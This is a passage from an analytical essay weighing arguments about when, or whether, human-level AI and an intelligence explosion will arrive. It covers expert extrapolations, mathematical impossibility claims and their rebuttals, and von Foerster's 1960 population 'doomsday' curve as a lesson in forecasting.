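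The experts may still have judged the percentages correctly. Suppose a dollar earns 10% a year and the target is ten billion dollars. After 217 years the account holds one billion, a tenth of the target. At the average rate so far, the rest would take almost two thousand more years, but with compound growth it takes only 24. Progress towards human-level AI might behave similarly if it depends on resources that grow exponentially. The brains of chimpanzees and humans are some evidence for this, since they differ in size by a factor of only three or four but very greatly in what they can do.

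Hanson could reply that AI may be short of something other than computing power. If a thousandfold increase in computing power took his experts' fields only 5% of the way, computing may never have been the main obstacle. Later developments in those fields should help decide between these readings.

Straight-line extrapolation has predicted progress in language poorly. Cardie's answer implied human-level ability in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196, although Kautz had noticed acceleration. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano says that translation "seems like a solved problem" and that AI already does routine writing and research perfectly. "Perfectly" is too generous, but even by a much less favourable judgement, the extrapolated dates are wrong by many decades. Husfeldt's field has also moved quickly. Language models explain almost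 anything in readable prose, though it is often hard to know whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

Robots have progressed much more slowly. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had repeatably demonstrated a robot helping an elderly person out of bed or with any similar task. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes for them by 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicted that AI would control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even Brooks's cautious date is nearly two thousand years earlier than the one Dollar's answer implies. Dollar seems to have been right, though, that grasping would lag behind most other fields.

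Progress in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation is harder to score. Language models handle many analogies and hold a great deal of knowledge, but without the explicit structures that researchers in those fields set out to build. Constraint satisfaction, finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling, had passed human level before Hanson asked. Yet Francesca Rossi, who works on constraint reasoning, told him that her field had covered 10% of the distance, so even close colleagues may have had different goals in mind.

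One general method, trained on text, has advanced several of these fields at once. That matters for a part of Hanson's case that doesn't depend on the percentages. In the 2019 interview he argued that the chance of an early surprise depends on how "lumpy" progress is. At one extreme, a single breakthrough brings human-level AI and could come in any year. If the average wait is 200 years, the yearly chance is 0.5%, which adds up to about 11% over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050. At the other extreme, progress comes in countless small steps, and the wait will be 200 years, give or take 10%. Hanson thinks AI is nearer the second extreme because most innovation is, from the speed of locomotives to the number of times scientists cite each other's papers, but language models look lumpier than that.

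### What Hanson expects now

Hanson's forecast has moved only slightly earlier. In 2019 he expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which he wrote for Blaze Media when GPT-3, an early large language model, was in the news, gives a median of about 2150, apparently his most recent date. He was "pretty sure" that it would not happen within thirty years. He wrote that striking demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that one wave of them had persuaded him to leave graduate school in 1983 for a career in AI. He prefers to track spending. The world economy spent far more on human workers than on machines, more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI, and AI's share was rising very slowly.

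In the more recent *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson maintains that recent events have taught us little about AI's effects on society. He allows that AI might bring the future sooner but gives no year for human-level AI. Rapid progress in language is a reason to doubt 2150, and neither piece explains why his experts' estimates for that field were so far off.

Hanson expects the transition to come late but happen quickly. Once AI can match human workers at the same cost, he expects the economy to double every few months, because factories could then make everything needed to build and run more factories. Brooks expects the transformation to take decades. A forecaster who accepted Brooks's account of adoption but rejected Hanson's account of research could therefore expect human-level AI fairly soon and its full effects much later.

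### Causes that could last for centuries

**Missing ideas.** Many researchers still think that current methods lack something. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. On Brooks's figure of ten to twenty years per idea, a two-century delay would require at least ten missing ideas, each discoverable only after the previous one, or a single exceptionally difficult idea.

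AI may also help to find them, though some evidence suggests it can't yet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models. Repeated failures over the next few years would be stronger evidence for a long delay than any survey.

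The growth in inputs that undermines Hanson's straight line could also stop. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needs a thousand times more computing power than today's largest systems use. Suppose also that chips stop getting cheaper, software stops getting more efficient, and spending on AI grows only as fast as the world economy. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, another of Hanson's essays, puts the economy's doubling time since 1980 at 24 years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take about 240 years at that rate.

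This calculation is the simplest way to get a two-century delay from ordinary economics, but it works only if chips and software nearly stop improving soon. If together they become 2% more efficient each year, the wait falls to about 142 years, and at 10% a year it falls to 56. Recent gains have been much faster than that.

Hanson's essay argues that falling fertility could delay the Singularity. He expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then decline, and he argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy. As the economy shrank, innovation would "grind to a halt", and it might not restart until fertility had recovered many centuries later. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, quoted by the economics writer James Pethokoukis, write that such a decline has never happened before in the history of the species. Pethokoukis adds that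 births are probably already too few to keep the population constant in the long run. The population trend is well supported, but the step from fewer people to almost no innovation is much more speculative, since a smaller population could put a larger share of its people into research. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would change this forecast if it came before the decline had gone too far.

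Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think slow human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI found many new drugs, for example, clinical trials would still take years. People also resist self-driving cars even though, they say, the cars are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Garicano similarly argues that the slowest steps in a process, or weak links, hold back growth however fast the other steps become. He adds that translation work has not decreased, even though machines now translate well.

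Slow adoption can delay transformative AI by decades, but it does much less to delay an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use their own systems in research without waiting for hospitals or courts. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives an even chance that this takes less than four years and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before society has finished adopting human-level AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the comparison with normal technology "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, but he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

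**War or collapse.** Brooks observes that outside events usually delay new technologies, though a bad enough one, such as a war, sometimes speeds them up. A war that destroyed the main chip factories would probably delay AI by years, but governments would have strong reasons to rebuild them. A delay of two centuries would require something closer to the loss of industrial civilization. Industry went from early steam railways to language models in about two hundred years, so survivors rebuilding at the same pace would need roughly that long. They would probably go faster, because they would have books and would know what is possible, but they might go slower, because the most accessible coal and oil would already be gone.

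Governments could also impose a moratorium. The idea has moved closer to ordinary politics. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists news from the autumn of 2026, including a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of frontier AI, China's rejection of that call, and a letter from employees of AI companies about the pace of that development. Patel's guests also discussed a global treaty, although Erdil thought it was too early for a pause.

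Starting a moratorium is only part of the difficulty, because it would also have to survive. If a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, the chance that it lasts two centuries is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.35%, through many changes of government in every country able to build advanced AI. Meanwhile, cheaper computers and better published methods would reduce what a violator needs. A pause of ten or twenty years is much easier to imagine, and it would move every near date in this debate without bringing any of them close to 2200. (A ban that never ended would belong with the arguments for "never".)

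### What remains of the case for two centuries

Ege Erdil is one of today's more prominent forecasters with long timelines. His median date for full automation is 2040. (The 2045 that Toby Ord reported was for remote work.) Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power and data can repeatedly make themselves ten times more efficient. He gives a fast explosion of that kind a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Both told Patel that this was not a huge difference. In 2018, the average guess in Ford's survey was almost sixty years later than Erdil's median.

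A median forecast of 2040 leaves some chance of a delay until the 2200s, but neither it nor the record of failed predictions is a reason to expect one. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which, as the joke goes, is always twenty years away. Shermer made the same joke with ten years. Past failures are a good reason to distrust a confident near date, but they aren't evidence for 2200 over 2060.

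Only the straight-line argument produced a figure of several centuries from the pace of research itself, and progress in language has badly damaged it. Brooks's time scales support something like one century, mainly for the effects of AI on the economy. The best remaining case for a long delay in human-level AI is that present methods stall short of the goal, and then computing, population or political permission fails before anyone finds better ones. Several things have to go wrong in succession for this to happen, so it deserves a small probability. On Hanson's account, human-level AI either comes within a few decades of the population peak or is delayed by many centuries, which makes the middle of the next century one of the less likely times for it to arrive.

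## The case that it will never happen

In Hanson's shrinking world, innovation restarts after some centuries, so even that scenario only delays the Singularity. A forecast of "never" needs a permanent obstacle. Some writers argue that mathematics rules out human-level AI. Others expect machines to surpass people at nearly everything without an intelligence explosion. Even if the Singularity is possible, humanity might die out first or permanently ban the research.

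The claim that AI will never reach human level is much stronger than the claim that the Singularity will never happen. If machines can't reach human level, Good's loop probably can't start, although an AI that was brilliant at AI research and hopeless at everything else might still start it. But the Singularity could fail to happen even if machines do reach human level. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years and still thought a Singularity improbable. Evidence that human-level AI is close therefore counts against people who call it impossible, but is consistent with Walsh's view.

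### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine whose general cognitive performance matches even a crow's. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument.

1. Human-level AI would need technology at least as intelligent as people are.
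2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system's behaviour takes a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

If all five premises hold, human-level AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith think this would also rule out the Singularity, because an AI trying to build something more intelligent than itself would at first have to persuade people to help it with a series of very complex goals, and only a human-level AI could do that. This last step is weaker than it looks, since AI companies already pay their staff to help with this work, so no machine has to persuade them.

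A complex system, in their sense, has energy constantly flowing through it, so it never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and both the way its parts interact and the range of states open to it change. They class turbulence as one of the simplest examples. They distinguish three senses of "impossible" (beyond present technology, against the laws of physics, and ruled out by mathematics) and mostly mean the last. Their model is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

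The most useful reply is William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, grants for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but disputes the three premises before that one.

Rapaport denies that AI researchers need to emulate the brain, which in his terms means doing what it does in the same way, step by step. He distinguishes this from simulating the brain, which only requires producing the same results, by any method. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. This objection has become much stronger since Landgrebe and Smith's book first appeared. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network that responds suitably in any given conversation. Rapaport remarks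 that ChatGPT arguably does respond suitably, though he doesn't think it understands what it produces. Its engineers built ChatGPT without a model of the human neurocognitive system.

Rapaport also asks why the model has to predict so well. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, and they think no car can have it on an open road. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either, and that the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall. People get through a complex world with partial and often mistaken models of it. He suspects that a mind has to ignore most of what goes on in order to act.

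Rapaport's most important objection concerns the word "cannot". It could mean that no *known* mathematics captures complex systems, which he calls the epistemic cannot, or that no mathematics ever could, which he calls the logical cannot. The conclusion "never" needs the logical one. Turing proved a logical cannot for the halting problem, but Landgrebe and Smith offer a long survey of methods that fall short and cite the opinion of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no such mathematics will be found. Rapaport points out that before Newton and Leibniz, physicists might have dismissed the possibility of calculus in much the same way.

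#### The 2026 version

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith returned with a more formal argument, based on ergodicity, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a single gambler who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After a hundred rounds, gamblers who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous amounts, but the typical gambler has 52 cents.

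Machine learning systems are normally guaranteed to perform well only if new data comes from the same distribution as their training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this guarantee never holds for the tasks that matter, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that have no precedent.

That's a fair criticism of the guarantee, but a system without one may still work. The gamble is non-ergodic and anyone can model it with a pocket calculator, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems. Their argument must then rest on the other properties of those systems, and there is still no proof that these make modeling impossible. They also hold that human brains are wholly physical and respond well to new situations without any preparation. So some physical process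 already does what they say machines can't, and brains learned from the same unrepeatable past.

They argue that simulating the physics of a brain on a computer would require measuring the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with everything the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has any idea how to do this. They add that their thesis would survive even if a brain could be simulated in principle, because they deny that anyone could obtain the model in practice. The measurement problem is a strong reason to expect no atom-by-atom copy of a brain, but the argument is much closer to Rapaport's epistemic cannot than to the mathematical impossibility they promised.

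The rest of their case concerns test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built to prevent this, leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith note that the new test's difficulty explains part of the gap, and that a flawed test can't show that models lack the ability it was meant to measure.

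Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests made of continually renewed material will show that machines can't cope with anything missing from their training data. AI progress up to late 2026 counts against this prediction. Models have improved a great deal on newer tests, and they have solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions can't have leaked into the training data because nobody had them. The claim about crows has held up better. No robot looks after itself in an unfamiliar wood as a crow does, and Kapoor and colleagues' rejected research papers suggest that open-ended work remains difficult too. These are gaps in what machines can do today, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument holds only if the gaps are permanent.

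### A proof about learning from data

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues do have a theorem, presented in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024). Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program for it exists. They claim that no engineer can find such a program by learning from data in any feasible amount of time.

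They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under absurdly favourable conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and has to find a program that fits in the available memory. The standard for success is very low. With some non-negligible probability, Ingenia must find a program that satisfies

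chance of a human-like response ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*, and n is the length of the situation's description in bits. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. With a margin of 1/n and a 1,000-bit description, a program would pass by succeeding 20.1% of the time.

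The theorem is that even this problem is intractable. Any method that always works needs time that grows so steeply with n that it can't handle situations of realistic complexity. The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle known to be intractable on standard assumptions.

The puzzle consists of strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could give it the labelled strings as though they were situations and behaviours, test the program it produced on fresh strings, repeat this enough times, and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, we would know that a perfect program exists; otherwise, we would know that none does. This would solve the puzzle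 quickly, which nobody can do, so Ingenia has no fast learning method.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever* quotes van Rooij calling the goal "impossible" and its pursuit a fool's errand, but the journal article explicitly states that human-level AI is possible in principle. Even so, waiting doesn't make an intractable problem easier, so if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would block this route for much longer than a few decades.

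The proof may not apply to human behaviour, because D changes meaning partway through, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, Ingenia's method has to work on whatever labelled strings the puzzle provides, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the puzzle, without any contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that a fast program could produce, but Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

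He shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Every line of the proof still holds, which would mean that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks were doing so by 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players move the pieces according to the rules, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. A learning method that starts with suitable assumptions (inductive biases) can exploit such regularities. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no such method can learn some core part of it.

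Guerzhoy considers one candidate for that core. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from the results, but they usually do this with pen and paper. If the written steps are in the training data, learning the algorithm may become much easier. If they aren't, it's unclear whether failing to learn it matters. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable either, and nobody has proved that it is.

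Today's language models cast further doubt on the theorem's use, though not on its mathematics. They choose among tens of thousands of next words and match what a person actually wrote far more often than chance. That seems to meet Ingenia's standard, at least for text. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that such success doesn't scale up to situations of full human complexity, and that machines seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. The models still make strange mistakes, but without the link between D and human behaviour, the theorem gives no reason to think that those mistakes must persist.

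### Superhuman AI without an explosion

Walsh, an AI researcher, defines the Singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He gives six reasons to doubt it will happen. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answers all six, although he had made several of the same points a year before Walsh.

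Walsh argues that being good at a task differs from being good at *getting better* at it, and he ranks this among his strongest objections. When he wrote, deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but a network that recognized speech did nothing to improve deep learning, which researchers improved slowly. People also learn a particular skill much more easily than they learn to learn. Yampolskiy replied that an AI better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research. He still thought this objection was the hardest to answer, because nobody knew whether anyone could improve intelligence in that way.

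Recent progress weakens this part of Walsh's case the most. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that machines that are good at tasks already speed up the development of machines. It is also less plausible now that the loop needs some unknown level of intelligence far above the human one. Walsh was right that human intelligence is not a natural tipping point, but machines that only matched human AI researchers could outnumber them and work faster.

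#### Gains that shrink

Diminishing returns are another matter. AI researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Walsh observes that a system could improve itself for ever and still get almost nowhere. If each gain is half the previous one, the total never more than doubles:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. The harmonic series does so:

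1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … = ∞

Both men are right about their series. In each, the first 1 can stand for the starting level and the later terms for the gains, so both systems begin with a 50% improvement. The table adds a system that improves by 50% every round. This is roughly what Chalmers assumes in his argument for an explosion, where a more intelligent machine is proportionately better at designing its successor.

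| Rounds of improvement | Each gain is half the last | Gains of ½, ⅓, ¼, … | 50% better every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 2.45 | 7.59 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.02 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5.20 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Yampolskiy's series has no limit, but it's a poor model of an explosion because it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten times the starting level. At one round a month, that is about a thousand years. For the series to produce an explosion, the rounds would have to get shorter. If each took half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, the total would in theory pass any level in a finite time. Walsh's series would still never exceed 2. The outcome therefore depends on both the size of the gains and the time between them, and we can't work out either from mathematics alone.

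The limit of 2 is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that the first gain is no more than half the starting level. If a system's first gain were ten times its starting level, it would end up 21 times as capable, even if each later gain were half the one before. No one knows what twice the intelligence would amount to, either. Walsh himself warns that growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. A factor that looks modest could make an enormous difference, as it does between chimpanzee and human brains.

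The philosopher David Thorstad gives the case for diminishing returns more empirical support in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that large increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the ratings of chess programs.

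The chip figures support Thorstad less than they first appear to. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of the result. If that ratio held, AI systems did the research, and twice the computing power meant twice the effective research staff, progress would speed up. Thorstad's point about linear gains undercuts this inference, because twice the computing power may well not mean twice the research.

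Some parts of research may also be hard to speed up. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Training runs and physical experiments are obvious candidates for the slow 10%. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and better methods might later shorten the slow part. But an intelligence explosion in Good's sense would require overcoming every such bottleneck in turn.

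METR's findings don't settle this, because a doubling of speed in about a year fits all three columns of the table, which hardly differ in their first rows. Diminishing returns would show up later, with each round of improvement bringing less than the one before even though AI does more of the work.

#### Physical and mathematical limits

Walsh adds that intelligence may have a limit. No machine can send signals faster than light, and complex abilities sometimes have limits that nobody can deduce from physics. His example is Dunbar's number, the observation that people maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Yampolskiy accepts that limits exist but thinks they may be so remote that progress towards them would look like an explosion. Neither has evidence about where the limit is, and Walsh acknowledges that it could be close to human intelligence or far above it.

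Tim Dettmers, a researcher who works on making AI models run efficiently, argued for a much closer limit in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025. He argued that computation is a physical process, and that moving data around a chip takes more and more resources relative to the calculation itself. In his view, the big gains in graphics processors are over, only a few one-off improvements remain, and each further step in AI needs exponentially more resources. He expected the scaling of models to continue for perhaps one or two more years.

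The second of those years has only just begun, so his forecast could still prove right. Its first year went poorly, because the speed-up that METR measured didn't come from faster growth in computing power. Better methods can evidently substitute for a good deal of extra hardware, at least for a time. Human-level intelligence is also physically possible, since a brain achieves it on about 20 watts. Dettmers's argument is better taken as a reason why present chips and methods might stall, which would support the case for delay. Whether it also rules out an explosion far beyond human level remains open.

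Walsh's last objection is that some problems remain out of reach however much a machine improves. Some, like the halting problem, have no general solution. For others, the work doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Yampolskiy seems to answer this sufficiently by arguing that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve every problem, only many more than people can, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

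### Possible, but prevented for good

Even if none of these obstacles is real and human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, the Singularity could still fail to happen. Chalmers argued that human-level AI would arrive "before long", but he said that this could mean within centuries, and he attached the condition "absent defeaters". The long time limit makes his claim easier to defend, but it also leaves centuries in which a defeater could occur.

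Extinction is the only obstacle that is certainly permanent, but it counts only if it comes before the Singularity. If a superintelligent machine killed everyone, the Singularity would already have happened. A collapse of civilization is much less final. Vinge's 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, which still treats the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, describes a scenario in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. The Singularity would never happen in that scenario only if every recovery fell short of it. If each recovery had a 20% chance of reaching the Singularity, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A permanent block would require lasting damage, such as the loss of fuels or metals that any later industry would need.

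Vinge also described an "age of failed dreams" that involves no disaster. Programmers never learn to use faster hardware well, ever larger software projects collapse, customers stop paying for better chips, and chips stop improving although physics would allow them to. This was a reasonable worry in 2007, but by late 2026 the opposite has happened. Companies can't buy chips fast enough, and software does things that few people expected.

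A prohibition would have to last forever, rather than for two centuries. If the yearly risk of breakdown is constant, however small, the chance of that is zero. A ban with a 0.1% risk per year has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. A permanent ban is possible only if the risk keeps falling, as it might if the ban became a custom that nobody thought of breaking. If the risk were 1% a year in the first century and halved in each century after that, the ban would have about a 13% chance of lasting forever.

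People might also lose interest without any ban, if AI at or somewhat below human level gave them what they wanted. Chalmers allowed that the machines might be disinclined to build their successors. The result would be a world with human-level AI and no explosion, which is Walsh's outcome for a different reason. But this lack of interest would have to extend to nearly every developer and every capable machine, because a single exception could start the loop.

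Progress in AI does not change whether events that could prevent the Singularity are possible. It may make some of them more likely, by giving governments more reason to impose a ban and by giving more people access to dangerous tools. But it also leaves less time for them to happen first. With a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that would permanently prevent the Singularity, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 18% if the Singularity is otherwise two hundred years away, and 2% if it is twenty years away.

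## Whether a growth curve can fix a date

The chance that something prevents the Singularity depends partly on how long it takes to arrive. One way to estimate that time is to fit a curve to past data and extend it, as Kurzweil does with computing power. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) did this with world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so we can see how such a forecast goes wrong.

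### The forecast

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly at first, then compete until their number levels off. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot suspected that people are different because they communicate. If people can cooperate against hunger and disease, a larger population may protect its members better, and its growth rate may rise with its size.

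They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. As t approaches 2026.87, the number in brackets approaches zero and N grows without limit.

The .87 falls in the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, writes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public, so it's hard to tell how seriously he meant the paper. But the paper did make a serious recommendation to cut the birth rate by about half, and it predicted an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years.

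### Why the curve reaches infinity

A population that grows at a constant percentage rate grows exponentially. Every doubling takes the same time, so the population is finite at every date.

Now suppose that the growth rate is itself proportional to the population. Twice as many people then have twice the percentage growth, which gives

dN/dt = N² ÷ C

where C is a constant. The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at the rate −(dN/dt) ÷ N², which is −1/C. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and a quantity that does that reaches zero on a definite date. Call this date t₀. When 1/N is zero, N is infinite, and before then

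N = C ÷ (t₀ − t)

This curve is a hyperbola, so the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

*End of the world in 2026?*, an online explanation of the model, derives a final date for a growth rate proportional to any positive power of N, not just N itself. The exponent of 0.99 in the 1960 formula corresponds to a growth rate proportional to about N^1.01. But if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of N, doubling times shrink roughly like the terms of Yampolskiy's harmonic series. Their total has no limit, so growth keeps accelerating without the population ever becoming infinite, and there is no final date.

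### Three good decades

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates, and Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) quotes the 2025 figure.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
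| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

World population was ahead of the formula for about thirty years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), notes that the hyperbola consistently beat demographers' standard projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. So a crude curve can do better than the experts for a long time.

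SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the population's fall behind the growth curve to around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead in 1994. The actual and predicted totals were so close then that the disagreement hardly matters.

The growth *rate* had left the curve well before that. Under the formula, annual growth is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and almost 4% in 2000. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), actual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, so it must have dropped below the formula's rate by the early 1980s, about ten years before the total did. In 1987 the forecast looked better than ever to anyone who checked only the total, although the growth rate was already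 falling when it should have been rising. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the reversal in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Population had grown so quickly mainly because fewer children died. Eventually child mortality was too low to fall much further, and meanwhile people had begun to want smaller families, in most places about two children.

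Even if family size had not changed, biological limits would have stopped the population from following the curve. National birth rates rarely exceed about 50 per 1,000 people a year. If the whole world had a birth rate that high and nobody died, the population would grow by 5% a year, and the formula requires faster growth than that from early 2007. A demographer in 1960 could have used this limit, which the curve alone does not show, to work out that the forecast would fail at least two decades before its final date.

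### What the margin of error left out

The paper gives the date as 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, or May 2021 to May 2032. The margin reflects noise in the 24 population estimates. Nobody knows exactly how many people lived in the year 1000, for example, and slightly different figures would make the best-fitting hyperbola reach infinity a few years earlier or later. But the calculation assumes that population follows a hyperbola and will continue to, so the margin doesn't include the chance that the curve is wrong.

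Taken literally, the range does not end until 2032. But if we move the final date to May 2032 and leave the other constants alone, the formula gives 27 billion people for the middle of 2025, more than three times the actual population. No date inside the margin fits that population. The margin was a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty in fitting the hyperbola, but readers could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about when the event would happen.

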